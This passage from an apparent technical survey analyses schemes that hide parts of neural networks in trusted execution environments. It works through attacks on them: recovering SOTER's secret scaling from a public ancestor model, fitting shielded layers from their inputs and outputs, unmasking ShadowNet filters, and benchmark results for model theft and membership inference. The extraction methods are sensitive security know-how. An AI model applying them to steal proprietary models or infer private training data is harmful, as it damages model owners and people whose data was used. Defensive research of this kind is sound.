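Shen and colleagues give no security reason for exposing 80% of the eligible operators. They let the client choose the fraction to suit the GPU's memory, which is risky if the client is also the attacker. They measured how the fraction affected speed. Exposing more operators generally made the network faster, although when 10–20% were exposed, the time spent switching between the enclave and the GPU could cancel the gain. At the default setting, SOTER ran up to about four times as fast as a network entirely inside the enclave.

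SOTER argues that exposing more operators does not weaken confidentiality, because each operator has its own coin. If so, all the protection comes from the coins and none from the shielded gaps between exposed operators. The gaps are also small. With an 80% chance of exposure, exposed operators come in runs of five on average. VGG19 has 41 qualifying operators, and only the 18 linear ones hold weights. Besides the first two operators, SOTER would shield about eight of the 41 on average, and only three or four of those would hold weights.

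In a test of model theft against VGG19 and a translation model, the attacker queried the victim to label synthetic inputs, then trained a copy on them. There were 10% as many of these inputs as examples in the training set. With plain exposed layers, the copy became much more accurate as the share of exposed layers grew. With SOTER, the copy was about as accurate as one made from a fully shielded model.

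However, the attacker filled in the unknown weights with random numbers instead of starting from a public ancestor, so it had nothing to compare the scaled weights with. When Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker a public ancestor, SOTER with 20% of layers shielded provided far less protection than the black-box baseline.

### Recovering the secret scalar

Suppose a company fine-tunes a public layer with four weights and SOTER multiplies the result by a coin of 7.

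| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ancestor | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Victim | 0.51 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Exposed weight (victim × 7) | 3.57 | −1.33 | 2.10 | 0.77 |
| Exposed ÷ public | 7.14 | 6.65 | 7.00 | 7.70 |
| Attacker's estimate of the victim | 0.505 | −0.188 | 0.297 | 0.109 |

The attacker sees the exposed weights and knows the public ones. All four ratios are close to 7, so the coin must be too. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, use a least-squares formula to combine such ratios. If $\tilde{w}$ is the list of exposed weights and $w_{\text{pub}}$ the list of public ones, the estimated scale is

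$$a = \frac{\tilde{w} \cdot w_{\text{pub}}}{\lVert w_{\text{pub}} \rVert^{2}}$$

Here the ratio is $2.758/0.39$, or about 7.07. Dividing the exposed weights by 7.07 gives the values in the last row of the table, which are about 1% below the victim's true weights and include the changes made by fine-tuning. A real layer may have millions of weights but still only one unknown coin.

The attack works because fine-tuning changes most weights very little. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared the direction of each weight-matrix column before and after fine-tuning. The average cosine distance was 0.0006, or about 2 degrees, while the closest other column in the public matrix was 0.80 away, or about 78 degrees. Multiplying a column by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so an attacker can match columns even if the designer has scaled and shuffled them.

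SOTER changes its coins every $n^2$ inferences for a weight matrix of size $n$. This is meant to stop attackers who learn from repeated queries, but an attacker who has a public ancestor of the model can estimate each new coin from the weights alone.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need the coin. In a plain chain of convolutions, ReLUs and fully connected layers without biases, leaving every coin in place multiplies all the logits by the same positive number. Logits of 2, 1 and −3 might become 14, 7 and −21, but the first class still has the largest logit. Scale does matter in networks with biases or ResNet shortcuts, because these add numbers that have to be in proportion.

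Wang and colleagues correct any remaining errors by training the surrogate on less than 1% as much data as was used to train the victim. They tested SOTER and four other schemes that scale or shuffle weights, using language models and an image classifier. On average, their surrogate was 1.67 times as accurate as the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 times for an attack on an unshielded model.

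Zhou and colleagues also classify SOTER as a pure scaling scheme, but they used TSQP, a scheme for networks with low-precision weights, to represent scaling in their tests. Their surrogates averaged 90.5% accuracy against TSQP, compared with 91.1% without shielding and 62.5% for the black-box baseline.

A stronger disguise would have to change the directions of the columns. Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, which adds a multiple of a secret vector to each column. Within about a year, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) described an attack on ArrowCloak, and Zhou and colleagues reached 90.3% average accuracy against it. Zhou and colleagues' replacement mixes columns and rows together and brought the average down to the black-box baseline, but they tested it only against an attack designed for the older schemes.

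### AegisDNN and faults in memory

*AegisDNN* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is designed to keep a network's answers correct and on time, for example in a self-driving car. It assumes an attacker who flips bits in memory, perhaps with a laser or by rapidly accessing neighbouring memory cells. AegisDNN puts the layers most sensitive to such faults in an SGX enclave, which blocks changes to them.

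To measure sensitivity, the team injected faults into one layer at a time and counted how often the network's top answer changed. They also measured how long each layer took in the enclave and on the GPU. In AlexNet, faults in the weights of layer 19 changed the answer 39% of the time, and the layer took 262 milliseconds in the enclave. For layer 17 the figures were 9% and 1,184 milliseconds, so layer 19 was a much better choice to shield.

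The researchers count 22 layers in AlexNet, which gives about 4.2 million possible placements. Testing all of them would have taken an estimated 33 years, so the researchers tested 1,024 random placements and fitted a linear model that predicts the failure rate of any other placement. A dynamic-programming search finds the lowest-overhead placement for short stretches of layers and combines these placements to cover longer stretches, keeping only combinations that meet the reliability target.

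The search can favour neighbouring layers over ones scattered through the network. If two consecutive layers are in the enclave, the activation passing between them never enters ordinary memory, so an attacker can't corrupt it and the device doesn't have to copy it. In the main tests, Xiang and colleagues allowed at most five separate groups of consecutive shielded layers.

With three small networks performing driving tasks under a targeted attack, AegisDNN gave the same answer as a fault-free system 93.1% of the time, compared with 57.9% for an unprotected GPU. Running everything in the enclave gave correct answers but missed about 97% of the deadlines.

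These results provide almost no evidence about confidentiality. Xiang and colleagues wanted to hide the critical weights because an attacker can use them to work out which bits to flip. They did not test model stealing or membership inference. Fault sensitivity mainly reflects how important a layer is to accuracy, but an important layer may be identical to a public one, in which case hiding it protects no secret.

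AegisDNN's designers did not offer it as a defence against theft, but Zhang and colleagues and *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) list it with SOTER among systems that shield intermediate layers to protect a model. Shen and colleagues reimplemented AegisDNN's method and used it to choose which layers to expose in their theft test. The test shows that AegisDNN is a poor defence against theft.

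### Fitting a shielded block from its inputs and outputs

A shielded layer in the middle of a network has a weakness that a final layer does not. Its input comes from an exposed layer and its output goes to another, so the attacker can record both. If $x_i$ is the activation that enters the TEE on query $i$ and $y_i$ the one that leaves, the attacker can train a replacement $g$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert g(x_i) - y_i \rVert^{2}$$

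This is much easier than training a whole surrogate on labels, because each query gives the attacker the layer's full output, which may contain tens of thousands of numbers.

Convolutions are especially exposed because they apply the same weights at every position in the image. In a middle layer of a ResNet-18, with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, each filter has $256 \times 9 = 2{,}304$ weights, plus a bias if there is one. If the output maps are 14 × 14 pixels, each image gives 196 linear equations for every filter. Twelve images would be enough to solve for all 590,080 weights and biases if the equations are independent. If the TEE also applies ReLU and half the outputs become zero, the attacker needs about 24 images. Rounding errors would increase the number somewhat, but it would probably remain far below the 500 queries in the surrogate attack on CIFAR-100.

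Several shielded layers in a row are harder for an attacker to fit, because the attacker can't see what passes between them. However, random selection produces few long runs of shielded layers. With SOTER's default setting, about 80% of the runs in a network like VGG19 would contain a single operator.

SOTER's coins do little to prevent this attack. The attacker would fit a scaled version of the hidden layer, but the next exposed layer takes its input at exactly that scale. SOTER also keeps the same coins long enough for the attack to work. For a matrix of size 512, it would change them after about 262,000 inferences. Like any other layer, the last fully connected layer has an 80% chance of running on the GPU, where the attacker can read the logits up to a common factor.

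Zhang and colleagues' surrogate attack did not use this information, so its results may overstate the protection from shielding middle layers.

Saini and colleagues attacked a design that shuffles the exposed weights and masks activations with noise from a fixed, precomputed set. They sent chosen inputs to find each layer's secret shuffling, used it to attack the next layer, and eventually recovered all the weights. Fresh noise for every activation, as in Slalom, would prevent an attacker from reading the input-output pairs, but all the non-linear layers would then have to be inside the enclave.

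### Why a secret selection rule adds little

Shen and colleagues argue that moving operators to the GPU individually protects the network's architecture, whereas exposing whole blocks reveals it. This might help a company with an unusual private design. But if the model has a public ancestor, the attacker already knows all its layers. They can match each exposed matrix to a public one by its shape and the directions of its columns, and the unmatched layers are the shielded ones. Even without an ancestor, the attacker can get the sizes of a shielded layer's input and output from the activations on either side of it.

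*TensorShield* (2025) therefore assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the defender chose the shielded part. This follows the standard security principle that a method should remain safe when everyone knows how it works.

Random selection could make theft easier. SOTER chooses the operators on the client's device, so two devices with the same model would usually shield different operators. If each operator has a 20% chance of being shielded, the chance that it is shielded on both devices is 4%, and on three devices 0.8%. An attacker who bought a few devices could collect nearly all the weights after the first two operators and remove the coins as before. The company could avoid this by shielding the same operators on every device, but then an attacker would need to identify them only once.

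## Shielding only the largest or most important weights

A designer can also shield a few weights from every layer, usually the largest, and leave the rest in ordinary memory. This needs very little secure memory, and the exposed part of the model often fails completely if someone runs it unchanged. But an attacker can fill in the missing weights before running it, and most designers of these schemes have run only weak tests of this attack.

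### The argument from pruning

Pruning makes a trained network smaller and faster by deleting some of its weights. Engineers often delete the weights closest to zero, which add little to the next layer's input, and then retrain the network to recover any lost accuracy. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020) based an encryption scheme called SEAL on this idea in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*. They argued that if a network works without its small weights, those weights hardly affect its security, so a designer needs to encrypt only the large ones.

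The pruning results don't quite support shielding only the largest weights. They show that a network can work without its small weights, but the attacker is missing the large ones. Pruned networks also recover accuracy through retraining, which an attacker can do as well.

Size isn't a reliable guide to which weights a network needs. *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which filters to protect, where a filter is the set of weights that produces one output channel. Its system uses homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, instead of a TEE. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the researchers removed one filter from the first convolutional layer and six from the second. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 94.5% when they chose filters with large weights, and to 76.6% when they chose filters one at a time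 by measuring the effect on accuracy.

This network was small enough that all 48,048 possible choices of which filters to protect could be checked. Each choice was scored on how well the network worked for authorised users and how badly it worked without the protected filters. The choice based on measured accuracy ranked first, and the choice based on size ranked 27,933rd.

The same problem arises in language models, some of which contain "super weights", individual weights whose removal badly damages the model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that high magnitude is not enough to identify them. Which weights are critical depends on where unusually large activations occur in each model family.

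### How Magnitude splits a layer

*Model Protection* (2022), by Hou and co-authors, proposed the scheme that later researchers call Magnitude. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the TEE holds the weights with the largest absolute values, along with the ReLU steps. The recommended share is 1% of the weights.

A layer can be split this way because, before ReLU, it only multiplies and adds. Let $W_S$ contain the shielded weights, with zeros everywhere else, and let $W_E$ contain the exposed ones. For an input $x$ and biases $b$, the layer's output is

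$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_S x + W_E x + b)$$

The ordinary processor can compute $W_E x$, which is nearly all the work, while the TEE computes $W_S x$, adds the two results and applies ReLU. For example, suppose the inputs are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the TEE holds the 0.9. The TEE computes 1.8, the ordinary processor computes 0.1, and the total is 1.9.

The shielded weights take up little memory. A ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights would have about 112,000 of them in the TEE. At four bytes for each value and four for its position, they would take up about 0.9 MB. The main overhead is probably the traffic into and out of the TEE, because every layer needs a result from the TEE before the next can start.

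This traffic can also reveal the hidden weights. In the ResNet-18 layer described earlier, one photograph gives about 98 usable equations for each filter after ReLU. Choosing weights by magnitude would hide only about 23 of each filter's 2,304 weights if the largest were spread evenly across filters. A single photograph could therefore be enough to recover the layer's hidden weights if the TEE releases its output unmasked.

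Zhang and colleagues report that Magnitude was originally tested only against attackers who had no public model or public data. In their own test, they filled in the shielded weights with weights from the public model that the protected model was derived from, and Magnitude then protected against theft about as poorly as shielding the last layer.

### Encrypting the largest rows in SEAL

SEAL protects against an attacker who opens a device and reads the data passing between its processor and memory chips. A hardware encryption engine handles about 8 GB per second, but a GPU's memory connection carries at least 160 GB per second. In simulations, encrypting all the data slowed a GPU by 30–38%, while SEAL slowed it by 5–7%.

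SEAL arranges a convolutional layer's weights in rows, one for each input channel. It adds up the absolute values in each row and encrypts the rows with the largest totals. It also encrypts the matching input channels, so that an attacker can't solve for the hidden weights as in the Magnitude example. Suppose an output is $Y = X_0\omega_0 + X_1\omega_1$, where $X_0$ and $X_1$ are input channels and $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ are their weights. If SEAL encrypts $X_0$ and $\omega_0$, an attacker who knows everything else can calculate their product but can't separate the two. SEAL fully encrypts the first two convolutional layers, the last convolutional layer and the final layer.

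Zuo and colleagues tested whether an attacker could rebuild three image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from their exposed weights. The attacker had 5,000 images, generated 40,000 more from them and used the original model's outputs as labels. The attacker then replaced the encrypted weights with random numbers and trained them while keeping the exposed weights fixed. The resulting copy was 94% accurate with nothing encrypted, 80% with a fifth of the weights encrypted, and about 75% with at least two-fifths encrypted, which is about what an attacker who saw no weights achieved. Zuo and colleagues settled on encrypting half the weights, because the attacker could otherwise use the copy to design images that fooled the original model.

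This is a better test than running only the exposed part, but freezing the exposed weights handicaps the attacker. Ren and colleagues found that adjusting all the weights always worked better. Zuo and colleagues themselves suggest that the frozen weights may have interfered with retraining. At some settings, images designed with the partly copied surrogate fooled the victim less often than images designed with a surrogate built without any exposed weights. In those cases, an attacker could do better by ignoring the exposed weights.

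The share of weights that needs encrypting also depends on how the network stores them. In *TT-SEAL*, Min, Jeon and colleagues (2026) applied SEAL's rule to an ordinary ResNet-18 and again needed to encrypt about half the weights. They then compressed the network by replacing its large blocks of weights with chains of smaller ones. Encrypting more than 90% of the compressed weights still gave less protection than encrypting them all. The researchers explain that compression removes redundancy, so each exposed weight reveals more.

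Their alternative scores each small block of weights by how strongly the network's loss and output respond to it, then finds the set of blocks that requires the least encryption while its combined score still reaches a tested threshold. With this rule, they needed to encrypt only 4.89–15.92% of the weights in three compressed networks. This suggests that selecting weights by sensitivity can work much better than selecting them by size, at least against their attack.

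### Altering a few small weights in NNSplitter

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) does almost the reverse of Magnitude. It chooses weights close to the median, which is nearly zero, and changes them so that the network fails. The altered network stays in ordinary memory. The TEE holds the positions of the altered weights and uses them to correct the affected output channels.

A program trained by reinforcement learning selects filters in each layer and receives a higher reward the further the network's accuracy falls. An optimiser then alters weights in those filters to increase the network's errors, with a penalty for each extra change. It keeps the new values within 95% of the network's original range so that they don't stand out as extremes.

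In a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, altering 876 of 28 million weights reduced accuracy from 92.39% to 10.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Altering the same number of randomly selected weights left accuracy at 91.42%. The altered weights' original values were all so close to −0.0007 that the TEE could use that one number for all of them without reducing accuracy. For 300 altered weights, it therefore stores 300 positions and one shared value.

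This saves memory, but it leaves nearly everything the network has learned outside the TEE, with some weights altered. An attacker who finds the altered weights can probably set them to zero and recover most of the accuracy. They would be easier to find if the network was fine-tuned from a public model, because fine-tuning rarely moves a weight from almost zero to one of the largest values in the network.

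Some attackers may not need an ancestor model. *DistShield* (Song, Xiong and Sun, 2026) reports that existing schemes of this type leave the altered weights in unusual clusters, which its attack used to recover more than 97% of a model's performance without any queries or training. The paper's own scheme alters 0.013% of the weights while preserving the overall distribution of values, and reportedly cut the accuracy of model-stealing attacks by a factor of ten. Preserving the distribution should defeat a search for unusual values, but it would not stop an attacker from comparing each weight with its public counterpart.

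### Disabling a network and preventing its repair

An exposed part that doesn't work may still be easy to repair. To tell whether a shield prevents repair, a researcher has to compare two attackers with the same number of examples, $n$. One starts from the exposed weights and reaches accuracy $A_{\text{repair}}(n)$. The other has no exposed weights and reaches $A_{\text{without}}(n)$. The value of the exposed part to the attacker is

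$$A_{\text{repair}}(n) - A_{\text{without}}(n)$$

A good shield against theft brings this close to zero. The accuracy of the exposed part before repair doesn't enter the formula.

Ren and colleagues provide the figures for such a comparison. They protected some filters in the first two convolutional layers, reset those filters in the attacker's copy, and retrained the whole copy on labelled images. They also trained networks from scratch on the same number of images.

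| Task and filters protected in the first two convolutional layers | Exposed part alone | Repaired, 100 images | From scratch, 100 images | Repaired, 1,000 images | From scratch, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 and 2 filters | 89.3% | 89.1% | 59.8% | 90.5% | 91.8% |
| Digits, 2 and 4 filters | 82.2% | 92.8% | 59.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Traffic signs, half | 69.0% | 86.1% | 27.6% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
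| Traffic signs, three-quarters | 38.0% | 68.7% | 27.6% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, half | 55.9% | 73.4% | 23.5% | 83.6% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, three-quarters | 24.9% | 21.8% | 23.5% | 58.2% | 49.9% |

On the digits, protecting more filters made the exposed part less accurate before repair but more accurate afterwards. A designer who looked only at accuracy before repair would wrongly conclude that the extra protection had helped.

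When half the filters in a traffic-sign network were protected, the exposed weights raised the accuracy of an attacker with 100 images by 58.5 percentage points. With 1,000 images the gain was only 1.2 points, because the attacker could train almost as good a network without the exposed weights. How effective the shield looks therefore depends heavily on how much data the attacker has.

The CIFAR-10 results are more encouraging. Shielding three-quarters of the filters in the first two layers (2.27% of all the filters in the network) reduced the value of the exposed weights to an attacker with 1,000 images from 33.7 points to 8.3. But Ren and colleagues trained this network from scratch, so their attacker had no public ancestor to use. The transfer-learning experiments suggest that for a fine-tuned network, the ancestor's first two layers would probably be good substitutes for the shielded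 ones.

NNSplitter also tests whether an attacker can repair the altered VGG-11 by fine-tuning it on a tenth of its training data, or 5,000 images. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 10.78% to 48.75%. A simpler method, resetting 5,504 numbers that control the scale and offset of activations, reduced accuracy nearly as far, to 13.77%, but fine-tuning raised it to 59.15%. In another comparison, altering only the first layer disabled the network as thoroughly as NNSplitter did, but gave almost no protection against fine-tuning. These results support spreading the changes over many layers.

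These results don't show that NNSplitter prevents theft, because Zhou and colleagues don't report how accurate an attacker's model would be without the exposed weights. In Ren and colleagues' tests, a different VGG network trained from scratch on only 1,000 images reached 49.9% on CIFAR-10. The attacker in the NNSplitter tests had five times as many images and reached 48.75%, so the attack method was probably poor.

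*AdvParams* (2021), which also alters selected weights, raises the same doubt. The paper reports that fine-tuning the protected networks on a tenth of the test set (1,000 images for CIFAR-10) brought accuracy to only 43.80% on CIFAR-10 and 61.66% on traffic signs, and it concludes that the method resists fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues got 49.9% and 91.5% on these tasks by training from scratch on 1,000 images. The networks and data splits differ, but low accuracy after fine-tuning is weak evidence of protection when an attacker might do better by training from scratch.

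The main selective schemes differ widely in how much they protect and in the attacks their designers tried.

| Scheme | Share protected | Attacker's starting point | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1% of weights | No public model | Naive attacks |
| SEAL | 50% of weights in most layers | Exposed weights, with random numbers in the gaps | Trained the missing weights on 45,000 images |
| PrivDNN | 2.27% of filters in the larger CIFAR-10 test | Exposed weights, with the missing filters reset | Retrained everything on up to 1,000 images |
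| NNSplitter | 0.001–0.037% of weights | The altered network | Limited extreme values, or fine-tuned on up to 10% of the training data |

None of these attackers filled the gaps from a public ancestor, although that is the obvious first step against a fine-tuned model.

### Four weights and their public ancestor

A unit with four weights shows why the ancestor matters so much. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model, and the unit's weights change as follows.

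| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ancestor | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Victim | 0.92 | −0.81 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Change | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.25 | −0.30 |

Suppose the designer shields the two largest weights, 0.92 and −0.81. The attacker replaces them with 0.90 and −0.80 from the public model and reads the other two, 0.30 and −0.20, from ordinary memory, which gives an almost perfect copy. This works because the company's training barely changed the shielded weights, and most of what it added is in the two exposed ones.

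Suppose the unit outputs "yes" when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. The next table shows its score for two inputs under different placements.

| Weights used | Score for input (1, 0, 0, 1) | Score for input (1, 1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 0.72 (yes) | −0.09 (no) |
| Public ancestor | 1.00 (yes) | 0.20 (yes) |
| Two largest shielded, gaps left at zero | −0.20 (no) | −0.20 (no) |
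| Two largest shielded, gaps filled from the ancestor | 0.70 (yes) | −0.10 (no) |
| Two most changed shielded, gaps left at zero | 0.92 (yes) | 0.11 (yes) |
| Two most changed shielded, gaps filled from the ancestor | 1.02 (yes) | 0.21 (yes) |

With the two largest weights missing, the unit gets the first input wrong and its scores bear little relation to the victim's. Filling the gaps with the ancestor's values repairs the unit without any training. With the two most changed weights missing, the unit gets the second input wrong, and the ancestor's values don't help, leaving the attacker with something very close to the public model.

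*TensorShield* also objects that ordinary measures of importance can favour weights that an attacker could take from the public model or easily retrain.

Shielding the largest weights makes more sense if there is no public ancestor, for example when a company has trained its own foundation model. *LoREnc* (2026) protects parts of such models and keeps the keys to restore them in hardware such as a TEE. Its stated aim is practical resistance to weight extraction and limited fine-tuning, and it does not promise that the hidden weights cannot be recovered.

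### Ranking weights by how much they changed

In the four-weight example, ranking weights by how much they changed from the public ancestor works better. In a real network, fine-tuning changes millions of weights slightly, so shielding the 1% that changed most may still leave most of the change exposed.

As a rough calculation, suppose the weight changes from ancestor to victim follow a bell curve centred on zero, and measure the distance between two networks as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights. The 1% of weights that changed most then account for about 8% of the squared change. An attacker who copies the other 99% and takes the rest from the ancestor gets a network whose distance from the victim is $\sqrt{0.08}$, or about 29%, of the ancestor's. If the designer instead shields 1% of the weights regardless of how much they changed, that figure is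 $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10%. Ranking by change is better, but it still lets the attacker cover about 71% of the distance. To hide half the squared change, the designer would have to shield about 12% of the weights.

Real changes may be more concentrated than this, which would help the designer. But distance is only a rough guide to what an attacker gains, because the parts of a model that change most are not necessarily the ones a task depends on. Li and colleagues found this in language models.

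The exposed weights can also help an attacker measure the hidden ones. In the four-weight unit, suppose the designer shields weights 3 and 4 and the device returns only "yes" or "no". The attacker sets the fourth input to 1 and the second and third to 0, then raises the first input from 0 until the answer changes, at about 0.217. The exposed first weight is 0.92, so the fourth must be about $-0.92 \times 0.217$, or −0.20. The same method with the second and third inputs gives the third weight. In a deep network, an attacker would need to control the unit's inputs and observe its output clearly, and many units have far more than two hidden weights. Still, hiding only a few weights in each unit leaves few unknowns to solve for.

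Ranking weights by how much they changed does not ensure that the hidden ones are hard to relearn either. In the earlier brightness example, every weight in the last layer changed, yet two queries were enough to recover them.

Shielding only the largest or most important weights may also do little to protect the training set. Zhang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on private data updates the exposed weights as well as the shielded ones, so both can carry private information. Many small changes to the exposed weights could together reveal that an example was in the training set, even if no single change is large enough for the designer to shield that weight.

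## How the four placements fare against the same attack

Most designers tested their own placement against an attacker they chose themselves, so their results are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues took one scheme from each placement and ran the same surrogate attack on all of them. At the settings they took from the designers' papers, every scheme usually let the attacker build a copy nearly as accurate as an unshielded network. Shielding the final layers defended against membership inference with much less overhead than the other placements, but that advantage depends heavily on how one measures membership leakage.

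### The schemes and their settings

Zhang and colleagues started with 15 systems that split a network between a TEE and a GPU. They dropped five, including three because those systems could not prevent theft, and sorted the other ten into five groups, four of which are the placements below. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, lists what each system was meant to protect.

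| Placement | Scheme tested | Part shielded in the test | Main aim of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layers | DarkneTZ | The last classification layer | Training-set membership |
| Early layers | Serdab | The first four layers | The user's input |
| Largest weights | Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights, and the ReLU steps | The model |
| Intermediate layers | SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with secret scaling of the rest | The model and the correctness of its answers |

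The schemes shield very different amounts of the network. DarkneTZ hides one small layer, while SOTER hides a fifth of all layers. The test therefore compares complete schemes, and a better score may just come from shielding more of the network.

The attack targeted three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16), each fine-tuned from a public model on four datasets. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have ten classes of everyday objects, CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and UTKFace has photographs of faces to be sorted into four racial categories. The attacker knew the public model, saw only the classifier's output labels, and could make queries numbering less than 1% of the training set's size, or fewer than 500 for the two CIFAR datasets and fewer than 198 for UTKFace.

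The team trained separate victim models for membership inference. They split each dataset into four parts: one to train the victim, one to serve as non-members, and two for the attacker to practise on. This gave the attacker plenty of data of the same kind as the victim's, which is a generous assumption if the private data are, say, hospital records.

### Attack success at the default settings

The multiples in the next table are the paper's own averages over the twelve combinations of network and dataset. The percentages are plain averages of the same results.

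| Part shielded | Accuracy of stolen copy | Relative to black-box baseline | Membership attack accuracy | Relative to black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.2% | 4.28× | 69.6% | 1.39× |
| Final layer | 78.3% | 3.92× | 63.9% | 1.28× |
| Early layers | 78.8% | 4.03× | 67.0% | 1.34× |
| Largest weights | 76.0% | 3.91× | 62.3% | 1.25× |
| Intermediate layers | 73.1% | 3.76× | 58.0% | 1.16× |
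| Whole network | 24.3% | 1.00× | 50.0% | 1.00× |

The highest possible multiple depends on the baseline. For membership attacks the baseline is 50%, so a perfect attack would score only 2×, and 1.28× is a bigger failure than it looks. For theft, the baseline varies by dataset. On UTKFace, an attacker facing a fully shielded network gets 45–49% of the answers right, so no copy can score much above 2×. On CIFAR-100 the baseline is 11–15%, so a copy of the same quality scores far higher.

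A fairer comparison is the share of the attacker's advantage that remains after shielding. Without a shield, a stolen copy is about 60 percentage points more accurate than the baseline. The attacker keeps about 90% of that gain against final-layer and early-layer shielding, 86% against Magnitude (which shields the largest weights) and 82% against SOTER. In membership inference, the attacker keeps 71% of the advantage against final-layer shielding, 87% against early-layer shielding, 63% against Magnitude and 41% against SOTER.

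Picking a different scheme for each network and dataset would not have helped much. Even if a designer had known in advance which scheme would do best in each case, the attacker would still have averaged 3.54 times the baseline for theft and 1.12 times for membership inference.

The results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 show what these averages look like in one case.

| ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Nothing shielded | Final layer | Early layers | Largest weights | Intermediate layers | Whole network |
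|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of stolen copy | 81.6% | 70.1% | 78.0% | 74.8% | 79.3% | 15.4% |
| Membership attack using confidence scores | 82.8% | 81.1% | 82.9% | 67.6% | 76.3% | 50.0% |
| Membership attack using gradients | 89.1% | 72.8% | 88.6% | 72.2% | 76.8% | 50.0% |

With the whole network in the TEE, the attacker reached 15.4% using fewer than 500 labels. With only the last layer shielded, the attacker reached 70.1% using about the same number. That was the best protection against theft among the four placements, but the attacker's result was still 4.5 times the baseline.

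Hiding the last layer hardly affected the membership attack that used confidence scores, because the attacker trained a replacement layer and read the scores from the copy. Mo and colleagues did not include this step when they reported that DarkneTZ reduced membership inference to chance. The attack that used gradients lost 16 points, probably because gradients computed through a replacement layer differ from the victim model's.

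Of the four placements, shielding the final layer gave the lowest theft accuracy on CIFAR-100 for all three networks, but the highest on STL-10 and UTKFace for both AlexNet and ResNet18. The number of queries per class may explain this. An attacker relearning the classifier from fewer than 500 labels averages fewer than five examples for each of CIFAR-100's hundred classes, but can get nearly 125 for each of UTKFace's four. A company whose model distinguishes thousands of products might therefore benefit more from shielding the last layer than the averages suggest, as long as it can limit the attacker's queries.

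Zhang and colleagues also used the stolen copies to craft misleading inputs. They altered images slightly to fool the copies, then gave those images to the victim model. The images fooled the victim 95–100% of the time under final-layer shielding, compared with 7–26% when the whole network was in the TEE.

### A fifth scheme that hides no weights

The remaining group has one member, ShadowNet, which keeps only non-linear steps such as ReLU in the TEE. It disguises the weights of the other layers by adding a random mask to each filter. It then includes the masks in the exposed layer as extra filters and shuffles the order. A layer with 100 filters has only 20 masks, so several filters share each mask.

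The masks vary far more than real weights do, and this gives them away. The attacker subtracts the disguised filters from one another in pairs. If one of them is $w + f$, where $w$ is a real filter and $f$ its mask, and the other is $f$ itself, then

$$(w + f) - f = w$$

and the result varies as little as ordinary weights, which tells the attacker that a mask has cancelled out. To restore the order, the attacker matches each recovered filter to the closest one in the public ancestor. This put more than 95% of the filters in the right place. Theft and membership inference against ShadowNet succeeded on average as often as against no shield at all, at 4.28 and 1.39 times the baseline.

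### How much of the network has to go inside

The obvious response to the attack is to shield more of the network. Zhang and colleagues enlarged each scheme's shielded part in steps until the attacker did about as badly as against a fully shielded network. They recorded the smallest share of the network's arithmetic that had to run in the TEE to achieve this. The first two rows below give their headline averages, and the other two give averages of the results in their appendix for the same twelve cases.

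| What the shield has to prevent | Final layers | Early layers | Largest weights | Intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | 82% | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| Membership inference from confidence scores | 17% | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| Membership inference from gradients | 15% | 67% | 65% | 38% |
| A difference in the copy's accuracy between members and non-members | 76% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

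Shielding layers starting from the output end has the lowest overhead in every row. This is the benchmark's strongest evidence for final-layer shielding, and it fits the finding that membership leakage grows with depth.

As a defence against theft, though, 82% is close to no saving at all. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that a TEE computes about 30 times more slowly than a GPU. If a share $s$ of the work runs in the TEE, and copying data between the two costs nothing, the network takes about

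$$30s + (1 - s)$$

times as long as it would on the GPU alone. For $s = 0.82$ that is about 25 times, compared with 30 for the whole network. For $s = 0.17$ it is about 6 times.

The 17% is also less modest than it looks, because arithmetic and memory are different things. The arithmetic in a convolution is

$$2 \times c_{\text{in}} \times k^2 \times h \times w \times c_{\text{out}}$$

where $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output channels, $k$ is the width of the filter, and $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the output. The number of weights is only $c_{\text{in}} \times k^2 \times c_{\text{out}}$. Late layers produce small feature maps from many channels, so they hold many weights but need little arithmetic. On 32 × 32 images, each of VGG16's last three convolutions has 2.36 million weights, or 9.4 MB at four bytes each, and accounts for only about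 3% of the arithmetic.

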